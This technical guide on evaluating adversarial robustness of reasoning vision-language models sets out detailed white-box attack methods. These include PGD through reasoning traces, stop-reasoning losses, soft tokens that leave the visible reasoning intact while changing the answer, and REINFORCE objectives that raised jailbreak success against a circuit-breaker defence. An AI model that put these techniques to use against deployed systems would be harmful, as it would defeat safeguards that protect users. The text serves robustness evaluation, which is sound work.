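The analogy breaks down because the perturbation influences the trace but not where a random crop falls. The paraphrases used in the defence PDA are like random crops in this respect. A language model paraphrases the user's question several times and breaks each version into simpler questions. A vision-language model answers these, and the defence combines the answers. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) compares the use of paraphrases to expectation over transformation. The model that writes the questions doesn't see the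 image, because a perturbed image might affect what it writes. An attacker who averaged gradients over sampled paraphrases would therefore be averaging over the right distribution.

A reasoning model processes the perturbed image and also generates the text, so the perturbation can affect the target's probability indirectly by changing the text. Averaging over more traces reduces the noise on the direct route, but even 1,000 traces would not capture this indirect effect. To include it, the attacker has to add the second term of the gradient, treating the target's probability after each trace as a constant weight. The gradient pass already computes everything needed for this term. The attacker can reduce the noise by subtracting from each weight the average target probability over the other sampled traces.

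Averaging also helps little when a model has little randomness. When Trinh and colleagues averaged over two samples in their attack on OpenVLA-OFT, which writes no reasoning trace, the robot's success rate fell by only another 1.7 points. This result is weak evidence of how much averaging would help against a model that samples thousands of tokens.

### Momentum, step size and restarts

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so averaging over reasoning traces before taking the sign can give a different result from averaging afterward. Suppose the model writes trace A 90% of the time and trace B 10%. Brightening a certain pixel raises the probability of "cube" by 1 unit after A and lowers it by 20 units after B. On average, brightening lowers the probability by 1.1 units (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1), so an attacker who wants the model to answer "cube" should darken the pixel. But with one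 new trace per step, PGD brightens it in nine steps out of ten, and the pixel ends up near its upper limit instead of its lower one.

Averaging the gradients of several traces before taking the sign solves this if the sample includes trace B. A sample of four traces often doesn't include it, but 81% of samples of 16 do.

Momentum averages gradients across steps without generating extra text. The attacker keeps a running total, v ← 0.9 · v + g, and steps along the sign of v instead of g. If every step uses a new trace and the underlying gradient changes slowly, this reduces the noise about as much as averaging 19 traces at each step. The benefit is much smaller if the attacker refreshes the trace every ten steps, because the gradients within each block share the same trace. By the end of a block, momentum reduces the noise only about as much as averaging two independent traces.

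Momentum also brings back the problem with average log loss, where the traces that make the target least likely dominate. The logarithm doesn't matter when each step uses only the sign of its own gradient, but it does when the attacker adds up gradients from different steps. The attacker should therefore accumulate gradients of the average probability, not its logarithm.

A common step size is a quarter of the perturbation budget. Trinh and colleagues used it for their ten-step attack, as did Arokiaraj and colleagues. It works well when most of the gradient signs are correct. If the gradients are very noisy and the steps are large, the last few traces determine each pixel's final value.

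Suppose the gradient sign for a pixel is right in only 55% of steps, independently each time, and ε is 16/255. With α = 4/255, the pixel moves back and forth across the allowed range and ends up, on average, only about 5 levels from its starting value in the right direction. With α = 1/255, the average is about 8 levels after 100 steps and would settle at 11.5 in a longer run. Smaller steps do better here because the pixel's position reflects more of the gradients, but the attack needs more of them. One compromise is to start at ε/4 and reduce the step size during the run.

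Transfer attacks provide some evidence that steadier optimisation helps. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares its attack with an earlier one, M-Attack, that is more sensitive to random cropping during optimisation. The new attack did better after 100 steps than M-Attack after 500 on all three models tested, and the paper attributes its stability to a more coherent optimisation path. The randomness in these attacks comes from crops and transformed target images, not from reasoning traces, so the gain may differ in size when the reasoning is regenerated.

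In ordinary PGD, a restart begins the search from a different perturbation. When the traces are random, it also gives the attacker a different sequence of traces. A full set of restarts with a new trace at every step would take a lot of compute. To use less, the attacker can run several frozen-trace attacks, each with a different trace, test the resulting images with free runs, and continue from the best image with regenerated traces. Generating five frozen traces per image for 200 images takes about 2 million tokens, half as many as running one attack per image that refreshes the trace every ten steps.

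Reusing the same random seed for each refresh can reduce the noise further. The model then writes the same text until the perturbation changes a token, so less of the difference between steps is due to chance. But after the first changed token, the rest of the trace can be completely different. The attack may also adapt to the chosen seeds, so results on those seeds can't serve as the final score.

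### Choosing the final image

With a classifier or a model with a fixed prefill, the loss depends only on the image, so the attacker can keep the image that gave the lowest loss. McDonald and colleagues recorded the loss at every step of their PGD attacks with a fixed prefill, and compared models by the lowest loss within ten steps of step 100 or step 300. When the model regenerates its trace, the loss can fall because the perturbation improved or because the model happened to write a more favourable trace.

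In the earlier football example, 10% of runs on the clean image produced trace B, which usually led to "cube", and the total success rate was 12.5%. Suppose an attacker runs 100 steps with a new trace each time, and the perturbation has no effect. At least one step will almost certainly sample trace B and have a loss of 0.22, which corresponds to a success rate of 80%. The image with the lowest loss would still have a true success rate of 12.5%.

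The attacker needs fresh free runs for each candidate image. Scoring all the candidates on one shared set of traces would bring back the frozen-trace problem, even though it would make the losses comparable. The attacker doesn't need to test every step, because with momentum and small step sizes, images from nearby steps will be similar. Saving the image every ten steps gives ten candidates.

Picking the candidate with the highest score tends to overestimate its success rate, because the attacker is partly selecting for luck. If ten images all have a true success rate of 12.5% and the attacker tests each one 20 times, the best score will be about 25% on average. Rerunning the top few candidates reduces the chance of picking a bad image, but the reported score should again come from new runs.

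### Where the compute goes

Refreshing the trace every ten steps cuts generation from 41 million tokens to 4.1 million, but it doesn't reduce the gradient computation. Each of the 20,000 steps still needs a forward and a backward pass over the image, prompt and trace, which adds up to about 41 million trace tokens whether the trace is frozen or new. These passes are faster per token than generation because the model can process a known trace in parallel but must generate new tokens one at a time. However, they need much more memory. Chen and colleagues had to halve the height and width of one set of images to fit the backward pass into GPU memory, and long traces increase the memory needed.

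Free-running tests can easily use more tokens than the refreshes. Five runs every ten steps add up to 10,000 runs for 200 images, or about 20 million tokens, five times as many as the refreshes use. The attacker can save some of these tokens by letting the model continue to an answer whenever it generates a new trace, which takes only a few more tokens and provides one free-running test of the current image. Final scoring with 20 runs per image adds about 8 million tokens.

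These figures grow in proportion to the length of the trace. If every trace ran to the 40,960 tokens that Qwen recommends as the maximum for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, refreshing at each step would take 819 million tokens, and refreshing every ten steps would take 82 million. As the reasoning budget grows, an evaluator with fixed compute therefore has to test fewer images, which makes the result less precise, or weaken the attack, which can make longer reasoning look like a defence.

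### Models that reason in vectors

Latent reasoning models represent their reasoning as vectors instead of sampled tokens. Each vector is a smooth function of the input and the earlier vectors, so an attacker can backpropagate from the answer through all the reasoning to the input. Each attack step recomputes the reasoning, and the gradient accounts for how the perturbation changes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between freezing the trace and regenerating it.

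In a September 2026 study, Chen and colleagues backpropagate through the latent reasoning steps in their text attacks. Their code runs the question through the model, feeds the last hidden vector back in as the next input for a set number of steps, and then compares the scores of the wrong and correct answers. The gradient passes back through all these steps to a short prefix before the question. Because the prefix consists of ordinary tokens, the gradient only ranks possible replacements, and the attack has to try them out. The study's PGD attacks on images do not backpropagate through the latent steps, because their loss is computed at a point just before the reasoning begins.

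Trinh and colleagues attacked RD-VLA, a robot model that reasons by applying the same block of layers 12 times before it acts. They backpropagated from the robot's actions through this reasoning to the pixels, using activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate values and recomputing them during the backward pass. Ten-step PGD cut the model's task success rate from 89.2% to 0.0%.

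Latent models have done worse than text-reasoning models in both studies, but part of the gap may come from the attack. A gradient through continuous reasoning is exact, while an attack on sampled text has to approximate or ignore the indirect route. When Chen and colleagues optimised a five-token prefix, the accuracy of CODI, a latent model built on Llama-3.2-1B, fell from 56% to 3.9% on mathematical word problems, about 7% of its original level. Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning in text, kept about 62% of its accuracy. The gap was much smaller with 30 fixed sentences that needed no gradients, such as "A week has 7 days." On average, CODI still correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got right without them, and Llama still correctly answered 73% of its own.

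However, gradient quality can't explain everything. With the same fixed sentences, which involve no gradient, another latent model, CoLaR, kept only 32% of its correct answers, while the text-reasoning model it was built on kept 86%. Random image noise, which also involves no gradient, cut RD-VLA's task success to 14.8% but left DeepThinkVLA at 92.7% and OpenVLA-OFT at 89.0%.

More latent reasoning did not help RD-VLA either. Trinh and colleagues ran it with 4, 8 and 12 rounds of reasoning, and it failed every task under attack. They also measured how far the perturbation shifted the robot's actions relative to ε, which can differ even when every task fails. The ratio was 48.7 with 4 and 8 rounds and 49.0 with 12. Because the attacker had a gradient through every round, a weaker attack on longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the flat result. The result comes from a single latent model,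 which had learned to act after 12 rounds and did worse on clean images with only 4.

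## Include attacks that change or shorten the reasoning

An attack that targets only the answer can fail on a model that is easy to mislead in other ways. Suppose a model is shown an image of a panda, and in its reasoning it describes black patches around the eyes and concludes that the animal is a panda. An attacker who targets only the answer has to make the model answer "monkey" right after writing "panda". It may be easier to make the model describe the patches as sunglasses, or answer before it has described anything.

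The attacker needs an objective that rewards useful changes to the reasoning as well as changes to the answer. Refreshing the reasoning trace during the attack isn't enough, because a loss on the answer alone still misses how the input can affect the answer by changing the reasoning.

### Answer, rationale and stop-reasoning attacks

*Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared three attacks on vision-language models that write a short rationale before answering. The models were OpenFlamingo-9B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and two sizes of MiniGPT4. The prompt asked for a rationale of at least three sentences and then an answer to a multiple-choice question. LLaVA needed fine-tuning to do this. The questions came from A-OKVQA, which requires common sense about a scene, and ScienceQA, which covers school science.

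The attacker could change only the image, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The main experiments used up to 200 PGD steps and an ε of 16, presumably 16/255.

With z for the rationale and y for the letter of the correct option, the attacker tries to raise one of these losses:

| Attack | Loss to raise |
|---|---|
| Answer | −log p(y \| z, x+δ) |
| Rationale | answer loss + distance between the new rationale and the clean one |
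| Stop-reasoning | answer loss + log p(answer template \| x+δ) |

The distance in the rationale attack is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The template in the stop-reasoning attack is a sentence such as "The answer is." followed by the end of the response. The attack makes the model likely to write this template first, which would end the response before any rationale.

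For all three, Wang and colleagues generated a response, ran it back through the model to compute the gradient, and generated a new response every ten steps. They describe giving the model the latest perturbed image, but their pseudocode gives it the original image. The pseudocode must be wrong, since the loss would then have no gradient with respect to the perturbation.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Accuracy with reasoning and no attack is 100% because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly with a rationale.

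| Model and questions | No reasoning, no attack | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, rationale attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA | 61.4 | 0.8 | 16.1 | 29.1 | 2.9 |
| MiniGPT4-7B, ScienceQA | 66.3 | 1.2 | 31.5 | 44.4 | 11.2 |
| MiniGPT4-13B, A-OKVQA | 42.7 | 1.5 | 18.0 | 36.8 | 10.5 |
| MiniGPT4-13B, ScienceQA | 63.6 | 13.8 | 33.8 | 45.7 | 30.9 |
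| OpenFlamingo-9B, A-OKVQA | 34.8 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, ScienceQA | 34.6 | 3.7 | 34.7 | 28.9 | 20.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, A-OKVQA | 92.2 | 0.7 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 83.2 | 1.1 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 22.4 |

An evaluator who ran only the answer attack on LLaVA would find that reasoning raised its accuracy under attack from about 1% to 57% on ScienceQA. The stop-reasoning attack cut that accuracy to 22%. It was the strongest attack on reasoning in every row of the results table, though on MiniGPT4-13B with ScienceQA it beat the answer attack by only 3 points.

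Reasoning gave almost no protection on easier tasks. When the model only had to choose among 4, 8 or 16 kinds of object, the answer attack left accuracy between 1% and 4% even with a rationale.

### Why changing the rationale was not enough

The rationale attack did worse than the answer attack on both sizes of MiniGPT4. Its extra term rewards any change from the clean text, including changes that don't affect the answer. For example, a rationale can be completely reworded and still mention the books that make "books" the right option. Wang and colleagues sorted 100 attacked samples per model by whether the attack had changed words needed to deduce the answer. Most successful attacks had changed such words, while samples with trivial changes or none tended to keep the correct answer.

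They also found that when the answer attack succeeded, the rationale had changed too in 84% of cases for OpenFlamingo, 98% for LLaVA and 100% for MiniGPT4. This is weaker evidence that the change caused the error, because the count doesn't separate new wording from new meaning, and they didn't compare it with how often random noise changes the rationale.

### How much of the gap comes from the procedure

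The experiment's rule for stopping attacks probably exaggerates the advantage of the stop-reasoning attack. Each attack ended as soon as the model gave a wrong answer in the forced pass. The model then responded freely once, and the researchers did not resume the attack if that response was correct. This rule hurts attacks that depend on a rationale the model may not write again. It matters much less when the answer comes first, because there is hardly any text before it that could change.

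Some of the stop-reasoning successes were also responses with no answer. In two of the paper's examples, the model stopped before choosing an option. Such a response counts as an error, but not as a success for an attacker who wants a particular option.

This may explain why the advantage was smaller in a test on MiniGPT4 with a randomly chosen wrong option as the target. On A-OKVQA, the stop-reasoning attack succeeded 62.84% of the time and the answer attack 61.19%, compared with a 13-point gap when any wrong answer counted as a success. More of the advantage remained on ScienceQA, where the rates were 64.91% and 49.87%.

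Losing the rationale can itself lower accuracy. MiniGPT4-7B got only 61.4% of the selected A-OKVQA questions right when it answered directly with no attack. LLaVA got 92.2% right in the same condition, so most of its fall to 12.0% must come from the attack on the answer.

### What later experiments add

Two 2026 studies suggest that how useful attacks on the reasoning are depends on how much the model relies on that reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B relied on it heavily when Chen and colleagues swapped reasoning traces.

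DeepThinkVLA, the robot model that writes a plan, seems to rely on that plan much less. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the object named in the plan with a wrong one, task success fell by only about 8 points. Their one-step image attack was an answer attack. They kept the clean plan fixed while raising the loss on the clean action tokens, then let the model write a new plan for scoring. A loss that targeted the plan's content would probably have gained little against this model, though it could still have affected the actions in other ways.

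An evaluator can check whether the answer depends on the reasoning before choosing an attack. For example, they can take a trace the model wrote for a picture of a cube, place it after a picture of a football, and see whether the answer matches the trace or the picture. If it matches the trace, attacks on the reasoning deserve much of the compute. If it matches the picture, the test is less conclusive, because models can give supplied text less weight than text they wrote themselves.

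### Soft tokens trained on fixed traces

The soft-token attack by Zaremba and colleagues tries to keep the reasoning intact and change only the answer. They sampled traces for a set of training problems at several reasoning budgets, then adjusted the soft tokens by gradient descent to maximise

log p(r | x, s) + log p(y* | r, x, s)

Here s stands for the soft tokens, r for one of these fixed traces, and y* for the wrong answer. The same soft tokens had to work across the whole training set. The researchers scored them on new problems, where the model generated its own reasoning.

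In one example, the correct answer was 259 and the attacker wanted 42. The attack placed a single soft token of unlimited norm in the prompt. The model factorised the number correctly, noted that it should ignore the tagged text, concluded that the answer was 259, and then answered 42. The loss rewards this behaviour. A person checking the trace for signs of an attack would have found none before the last line.

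Fixing the traces leaves out soft tokens that work by changing the reasoning. Suppose a soft token made the model skip its usual reasoning in 95% of runs and answer 42 after a short, mistaken trace. The attack would succeed in at least 95% of runs, but the model would write each fixed trace about 20 times less often, which would worsen the first part of the objective by about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). Gradient descent would therefore tend to move away from such a solution.

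The objective may also become harder to satisfy as the reasoning gets longer. If every token counts equally, a soft token that lowers each trace token's probability by 0.1% adds a penalty of 0.1 over 100 tokens and 2 over 2,000, while the wrong answer remains a token or two long. A larger reasoning budget could therefore weaken the attack even if the model were no better at ignoring the tagged text. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped the model in nearly all the soft-token tasks, which this effect could partly explain.

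The norm-capped soft tokens are more like a small change to an image than the unlimited ones are. Every few steps, the researchers scaled the soft tokens back to the average norm of ordinary embeddings, similar to how PGD returns pixels to the allowed range. Training was somewhat unstable.

One of their examples supports their suspicion that this attack could have been stronger. With norm-capped tokens in the prompt, the model kept returning to the tagged text, interpreted it differently each time, and finally gave the correct product of 86 and 72. The training was meant to keep the usual reasoning and change the answer, but here it did neither. Other soft tokens within the same norm might have done much better, perhaps by steering the reasoning elsewhere. Even so, the attack worked quite well at the reasoning budgets tested when it used enough capped tokens.

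### Unusually short and unusually long reasoning

Reasoning models usually determine when to stop reasoning, so an attacker can also try to change how long they reason. Zaremba and colleagues use "think less" for attacks that reduce the amount of reasoning. The models they tested were generally easier to attack when they reasoned briefly. They combined one "think less" prompt, found by human testers, with 64 worked examples of the attacker's pattern. On o1-mini, this clearly worked better than the same kind of attack without the extra prompt. OpenAI's larger o1-preview resisted it better, though the researchers note that a different prompt might work on that model too.

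They also checked whether their other attacks succeeded by reducing the amount of reasoning. In most cases the amount hardly changed under attack, and with norm-capped soft tokens it sometimes increased. Less reasoning therefore can't explain most of the successes in their study.

A white-box attacker who controls an image could aim for the same effect directly. For a model that ends its trace with a special marker, the stop-reasoning loss to minimise becomes

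−log p(end marker | x+δ) − λ · log p(y* | end marker, x+δ)

where the marker is the first thing the model writes and λ sets the weight of the answer. This has the same form as the loss in *TRAP*, with an empty trace as the chosen one. If the model writes the marker immediately in 90% of runs and then gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, the attack succeeds in at least 81% of free runs. The bound stays useful because the chosen trace is so short. Wang and colleagues tested only models prompted to write a few sentences, so it remains to be seen whether a small perturbation can do this to a model trained to reason at length.

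This loss takes little compute because each step processes only the image, the prompt and a few tokens. The attacker needs no generated traces, and the compute required doesn't rise with the reasoning budget. If the budget is only a maximum, a perturbation that makes the model stop reasoning immediately works just as well with 16,000 tokens available as with 100. An evaluator who enforces a minimum reasoning length would block this attack, but the results would then apply only to deployments that also enforce it.

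A deployed system could look for unusually short traces, which Zaremba and colleagues count as an advantage for the defender. Wang and colleagues, however, report that a simple check on the output produced many false alarms, because easy images need no reasoning. The check may work better for a model that nearly always writes a long trace, but the evaluator would need to measure the false-alarm rate on clean images.

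Very long reasoning can also be a warning sign. Zaremba and colleagues call it "nerd sniping" when the model gets stuck in unproductive reasoning. They compared responses that used different amounts of reasoning at the same requested level. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often among the longest 5% of responses than among those of median length.

This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Harder problems, or attacks that confuse the model, may lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. But some attacks did exploit the effect. In one set of experiments, a second language model proposed attacks and revised them after each failure, and it sometimes found ways to distract the target model into abnormally long reasoning.

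The image version would lower the probability of the end marker throughout the trace. It would be harder to optimise than the attack that stops the reasoning, because it has to keep working as the model writes new text. With either attack, it helps to record the length of every trace alongside the result, since an average over all runs can hide failures in the shortest and longest traces.

### A gradient that covers the whole response

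The attacks so far require the attacker to guess which change to the reasoning will help. Geisler and colleagues avoid this guesswork by sampling whole responses and making the successful ones more likely.

Write s now for a complete response, including the trace and the answer, and R(s) for its reward, such as 1 for "cube" and 0 for anything else. The attacker maximises the average reward,

J(δ) = Σ_s p(s | x+δ) · R(s)

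The perturbation changes how likely each response is, but the reward for a given response stays the same. The gradient is therefore

∇J(δ) = Σ_s R(s) · ∇p(s | x+δ) = E_s[ R(s) · ∇log p(s | x+δ) ]

The last step uses the same substitution as the two-term gradient. The attacker samples K responses, computes the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to the pixels, and averages these gradients, weighting each by its response's reward. This method of estimating a gradient is called REINFORCE, and statisticians call ∇log p the score function.

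The two-term gradient computes the answer's probability exactly and samples only the trace. REINFORCE samples both the trace and the answer, which adds noise but lets the attacker use any reward that a grader can compute. For example, a grader can accept "cube", "a cube" and "it's a cube" as the same answer.

In their experiments, Geisler and colleagues used a second language model as the grader and asked it whether a response showed the unwanted behaviour. Their formula for the reward simplifies to a/(a + b), where a is the probability that the grader replies "yes" and b is the probability of its most likely other reply. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, the reward is about 0.67. In practice the reward was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the attack had little guidance until some response succeeded.

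### Baselines and noise

With rewards of 0 and 1, the basic estimator uses only the successful responses. Subtracting a baseline lets the attacker learn from the failures too. This doesn't bias the gradient, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. Their gradients therefore add up to 0, and the average of ∇log p is 0 as well. Multiplying it by any constant b still gives 0, so

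∇J(δ) = E_s[ (R(s) − b) · ∇log p(s | x+δ) ]

Geisler and colleagues start from a leave-one-out baseline, in which b for each response is the average reward of the others. If one response in four succeeds, it gets a weight of 1 and each failure gets −1/3. The attack then tries to make the successful response more likely and the failures less likely.

In the football example, the model answers "cube" 80% of the time after trace B and 5% of the time after trace A, or 12.5% overall on the clean image. Subtracting the overall rate from each trace's rate gives B an average weight of 0.675 and A an average weight of −0.075. The gradient therefore points towards perturbations that make B more likely, an attack that PGD on frozen trace A could not find.

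But there is a 59% chance that none of four sampled responses contains "cube", in which case all the weights are zero and the step is wasted. Geisler and colleagues avoid this by adding an imaginary response with a reward of 0.1 to each baseline. With four real responses, every weight is then −0.025 if all fail, which moves the attack away from those responses, and 0.225 if all succeed, which moves it towards them.

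In image attacks, PGD discards the size of the gradient, so a batch of four failures would move each pixel as far as a batch with a clear success, even though it contains much less information. Adding up the gradients over several steps before taking the sign gives batches with larger gradients more influence.

Longer traces make the gradient estimate noisier. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the gradient of each term averages zero given the preceding text. These gradients behave roughly like independent errors, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The variance would be about 16 times higher for a response of 2,048 tokens than for one of 128, and the attacker would need about 16 times as many samples to compensate.

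Geisler and colleagues kept the problem manageable by optimising on at most 128 tokens per response and giving the first token five times the weight of the last. They also used a deliberately biased sample of up to four responses: one from a fixed starting target, one from greedy decoding, one from random sampling and, once the attack had found one, an earlier successful response.

Storing successes would help in the football example, because the attacker would have to find trace B only once. But the model may stop writing the stored trace, as can happen with a frozen trace. Free runs on the final image would show whether this had happened.

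### What the REINFORCE results show

The experiments compared REINFORCE with the usual objective, which is to make the response begin with a fixed opening, on 200 requests that models are trained to refuse. One attack run with both objectives was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which changes one token of the prompt at a time and tests 512 candidates per step. REINFORCE raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%. With a version of PGD adapted to text, REINFORCE raised the success rate from 57% to 69% on the same model, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B.

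Against a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers, GCG succeeded 2% of the time with the fixed opening and 23% with REINFORCE, using the same starting target and all the requests. The paper's abstract reports a rise to 50%, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 2%. It comes from runs that started from better targets, taken from successful attacks on the undefended model, and covers only the requests on which those attacks had worked.

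Even the smaller increase shows that the fixed target made the model look much more robust than it was. The weights, the defence and the number of tokens the attacker could change were the same in both cases. An evaluator who ran only the standard attack would have concluded that the defence stopped almost every attack.

The attacked models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 1.1 and Vicuna 1.5 families, none of which are reasoning models. The results therefore support the general point about fixed targets, but they don't show that REINFORCE works well through thousands of tokens of reasoning.

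It would also take a lot of compute. Each step of REINFORCE with PGD took 33 times as much compute as a step of ordinary PGD, even with such short responses. The method still had a good success rate for its total running time, partly because ordinary PGD's objective stopped improving.

In further tests on Llama 3 8B, adding one random response to the fixed target left the success rate almost unchanged, at 36%. The rate rose to 56% when the researchers also extended the fixed target to 128 tokens and stored successful responses, and to 73% when they added the greedy response as well. Random sampling alone was apparently too noisy, or succeeded too rarely, to help.

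The choice among candidates mattered more than the gradient. When Geisler and colleagues generated GCG's candidates at random and used the REINFORCE objective only to select the best one, the attack still beat standard GCG by a wide margin. This is encouraging for attacks on long traces, because even if the REINFORCE gradient is too noisy to follow, an attacker can produce candidate images with losses that take less compute and choose among them by how often the model gives the wrong answer in free runs.

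### Combine attacks on each image

Different images may be vulnerable to different attacks. Wang and colleagues show some images that resist both the answer and rationale attacks but not the stop-reasoning attack, and others that resist only the answer attack. To find the worst case, an evaluator should therefore try several attacks on each image and keep the perturbation that works best.

It is sensible to start with the loss that ends the reasoning immediately, since it needs no generated traces, and then run the answer attack with refreshed traces. If free runs have produced a short trace that often leads to the wrong answer, the evaluator can add a chosen-trace attack. REINFORCE can then start from the most successful image so far, where successes are common enough to give a usable gradient. If it started from a clean image with a 1% success rate, four samples would contain no success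 96% of the time.

As before, the final score should come from new free runs on the chosen image. Results should be reported for each attack separately and for all attacks combined. Enforcing a minimum trace length might be a useful defence if only the loss that ends the reasoning succeeds, but it probably wouldn't help if the answer attack succeeds just as often.

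## Test how prefilled text changes the result

Many white-box tests place text in the model's response, such as a frozen trace, an end-of-reasoning marker or the opening of an answer. This text can change the result even when the model, the image and the perturbation budget stay the same. The most direct evidence comes from McDonald and colleagues, who attacked three models with and without a security specification and compared a correct prefill with random tokens and with no prefill.

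### A prefilled description and a security specification

All three models belong to the LLaVA family and answer without reasoning first. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 has an image encoder fine-tuned on attacks with ε = 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had the most adversarial training. It was trained on attacks with ε = 8/255 both when its encoder learned to represent images and when the full model learned to follow instructions about them. On questions about images under PGD attack, accuracy was 0% for LLaVA, 31% for FARE-LLaVA and 59.5% for Delta2-LLaVA.

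The test image showed baseball players, with the added text "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore." PGD then perturbed the image for 300 steps, with ε = 16/255, to make the model write those two sentences. The plain prompt asked for a description of the image. The security specification told the model not to let text in the image influence its answer, and to describe only the non-text parts.

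In the main experiment, the researchers prefilled a correct one-sentence description of the players and their matching blue jerseys. The attacker's target came immediately after this description, so the model could satisfy the specification by stopping. In a variant, they replaced the description with the same number of random tokens.

The table gives the attacker's loss, so higher numbers mean a more robust model. Each figure is the average of two runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

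| Model | Prefill | Step 100, plain prompt | Step 100, specification | Step 300, plain prompt | Step 300, specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Description | 6.4 (1.4) | 2.9 (0.8) | 2.0 (2.6) | Attack succeeded |
| LLaVA | Random tokens | 7.6 (0.8) | 4.8 (2.1) | 6.2 (0.9) | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | Description | 7.5 (0.4) | 9.3 (1.1) | 7.0 (0.5) | 7.2 (0.3) |
| FARE-LLaVA | Random tokens | 7.9 (0.6) | 9.8 (0.3) | 7.4 (1.6) | 9.2 (0.6) |
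| Delta2-LLaVA | Description | 13.5 (0.0) | 21.2 (0.0) | 12.4 (0.0) | 21.1 (0.0) |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Random tokens | 11.4 (0.8) | 12.5 (0.2) | 11.3 (0.8) | 12.3 (0.3) |

With the description prefilled, the specification raised the loss on Delta2-LLaVA from 12.4 to 21.1 at step 300. With random tokens instead, the loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. With no prefill, the specification did not make any of the three models more robust.

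These losses are presumably sums over the target's tokens, because an average of 12.4 per token would be worse than the 10.4 from picking every token at random from LLaVA's vocabulary of 32,000. As a sum, 12.4 means the model would write the target about once in 240,000 runs, and 21.1 means about once in 1.5 billion. The specification therefore made the target about 6,000 times less likely. This widened the safety margin but didn't lower the attack's success rate, because the attack had also failed without the specification.

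For LLaVA, the specification seems to have helped the attacker. McDonald and colleagues think this is probably because their attack was stronger than those in earlier work, but they used the same attack with and without the specification, so its strength alone can't explain the difference. The specification may have helped because it mentions text three times, which could have made the model pay more attention to the text in the image.

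The evidence that the specification made the attack easier is also weak. Two runs with an average loss of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.6 must have had losses of about 0.2 and 3.8, so one attack nearly succeeded with the plain prompt. The random-token runs are somewhat more convincing, because the loss with the plain prompt was still 6.2 when the attack with the specification had already succeeded.

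### Why a finished description might help

McDonald and colleagues suggest that the prefilled description completes the task. If the model stops there, it has described the image and ignored the text, as the specification requires. The specification may therefore make the model more likely to stop, which leaves less probability for the attacker's target. Random tokens don't complete the task, so stopping after them satisfies neither the request nor the specification.

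This explanation fits the results for Delta2-LLaVA. But the description also completes the plain request, and with that prompt it made little difference. The loss at step 300 was 12.4 after the description and 11.3 after random tokens. The explanation is incomplete without a reason why a finished description makes stopping much more likely only when the specification is present. Perhaps the plain request leaves room for more detail, including what the text in the image says.

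That suggests another explanation. The target repeats the text in the image, so a model that has described the players might naturally go on to read out the text. The specification rules this out, so it could make the target less likely without making the model more likely to stop. For example, it could make another sentence about the players more likely.

The token probabilities could show which explanation is right. The end-of-response token is mainly an alternative to the first word of the target, "You". Once the model has written "You", it is unlikely to stop there under either prompt. If the stopping explanation is right, most of the 8.7-point increase in loss should fall on the first token. If the increase is spread across the target, the specification has also made the rest of the insult less likely.

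The probability of stopping would have to be very high to explain the whole increase. If the model stops 90% of the time after the description with the plain prompt, it would have to stop about 99.998% of the time with the specification to make every other continuation 6,000 times less likely. This is possible for a model that almost always ends its response after one sentence. An evaluator can measure the probability directly.

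The random-token control also changes more than task completion, because a response that begins with nonsense may make the model worse at following any instruction. A better control would cut the correct description off halfway, or use a complete, fluent description of a different image. If the specification helps after the whole description but not after half of it, the stopping explanation becomes much more likely.

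FARE-LLaVA doesn't show the same dependence on the prefill. At step 100, the specification raised its loss by 1.8 after the description and 1.9 after random tokens. At step 300, it raised the loss by 0.2 after the description and 1.8 after random tokens, the reverse of the pattern in Delta2-LLaVA. The runs varied too much to conclude that random tokens helped more, but they give no evidence that the content of the prefill mattered for this model.

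### Losses before the attack and the number of runs

The prompt and the prefill affect how likely the target is before the attacker changes any pixels. The paper's tables begin at step 100, so the starting losses in the following two examples are invented. If Delta2-LLaVA began with a loss of 22 with the specification and 14 with the plain prompt, PGD would have lowered the loss by only 1 or 2 points in either case, and the large gap at step 300 would mostly reflect the different starting points. If both losses began at 30, the specification would have halved the attacker's progress, from about 18 points to 9.

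Between steps 100 and 300, the loss on Delta2-LLaVA fell by 0.1 with the specification and by 1.1 with the plain prompt, so the attack with the specification had nearly stalled. It may never have moved the loss far, but it could also have made nearly all its progress in the first 100 steps, or stalled because its step size was too large.

A low target probability on the clean image helps a defender because the attack has to raise it further, but it isn't evidence that the model resists perturbations better. An evaluator who compares prefills or prompts should therefore report both the loss on the clean image and the final loss, and compare how much each attack reduced the loss.

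Another limitation is the small number of runs, all with the same image, target and description. Repeating the experiment on one image can't show how the result varies across images. The gap of 8.7 is not random variation between runs, because the losses within each pair of runs agree to the first decimal place. But such close agreement may mean that the repeated runs were almost the same run. With random tokens, Delta2-LLaVA's loss increased by 1.0, which is close to the variation between runs, so it could be a small real effect or no effect.

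### The hypothesis that robust models gain more

McDonald and colleagues use these results to support their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). According to this hypothesis, extra computation while answering defends a model better when its training data better reflects the components of the attacked data. A model can't follow an instruction about a perturbed image it can't interpret, however much text it processes. Training on perturbed images lets the model interpret them, and extra computation then helps it follow the instruction more reliably.

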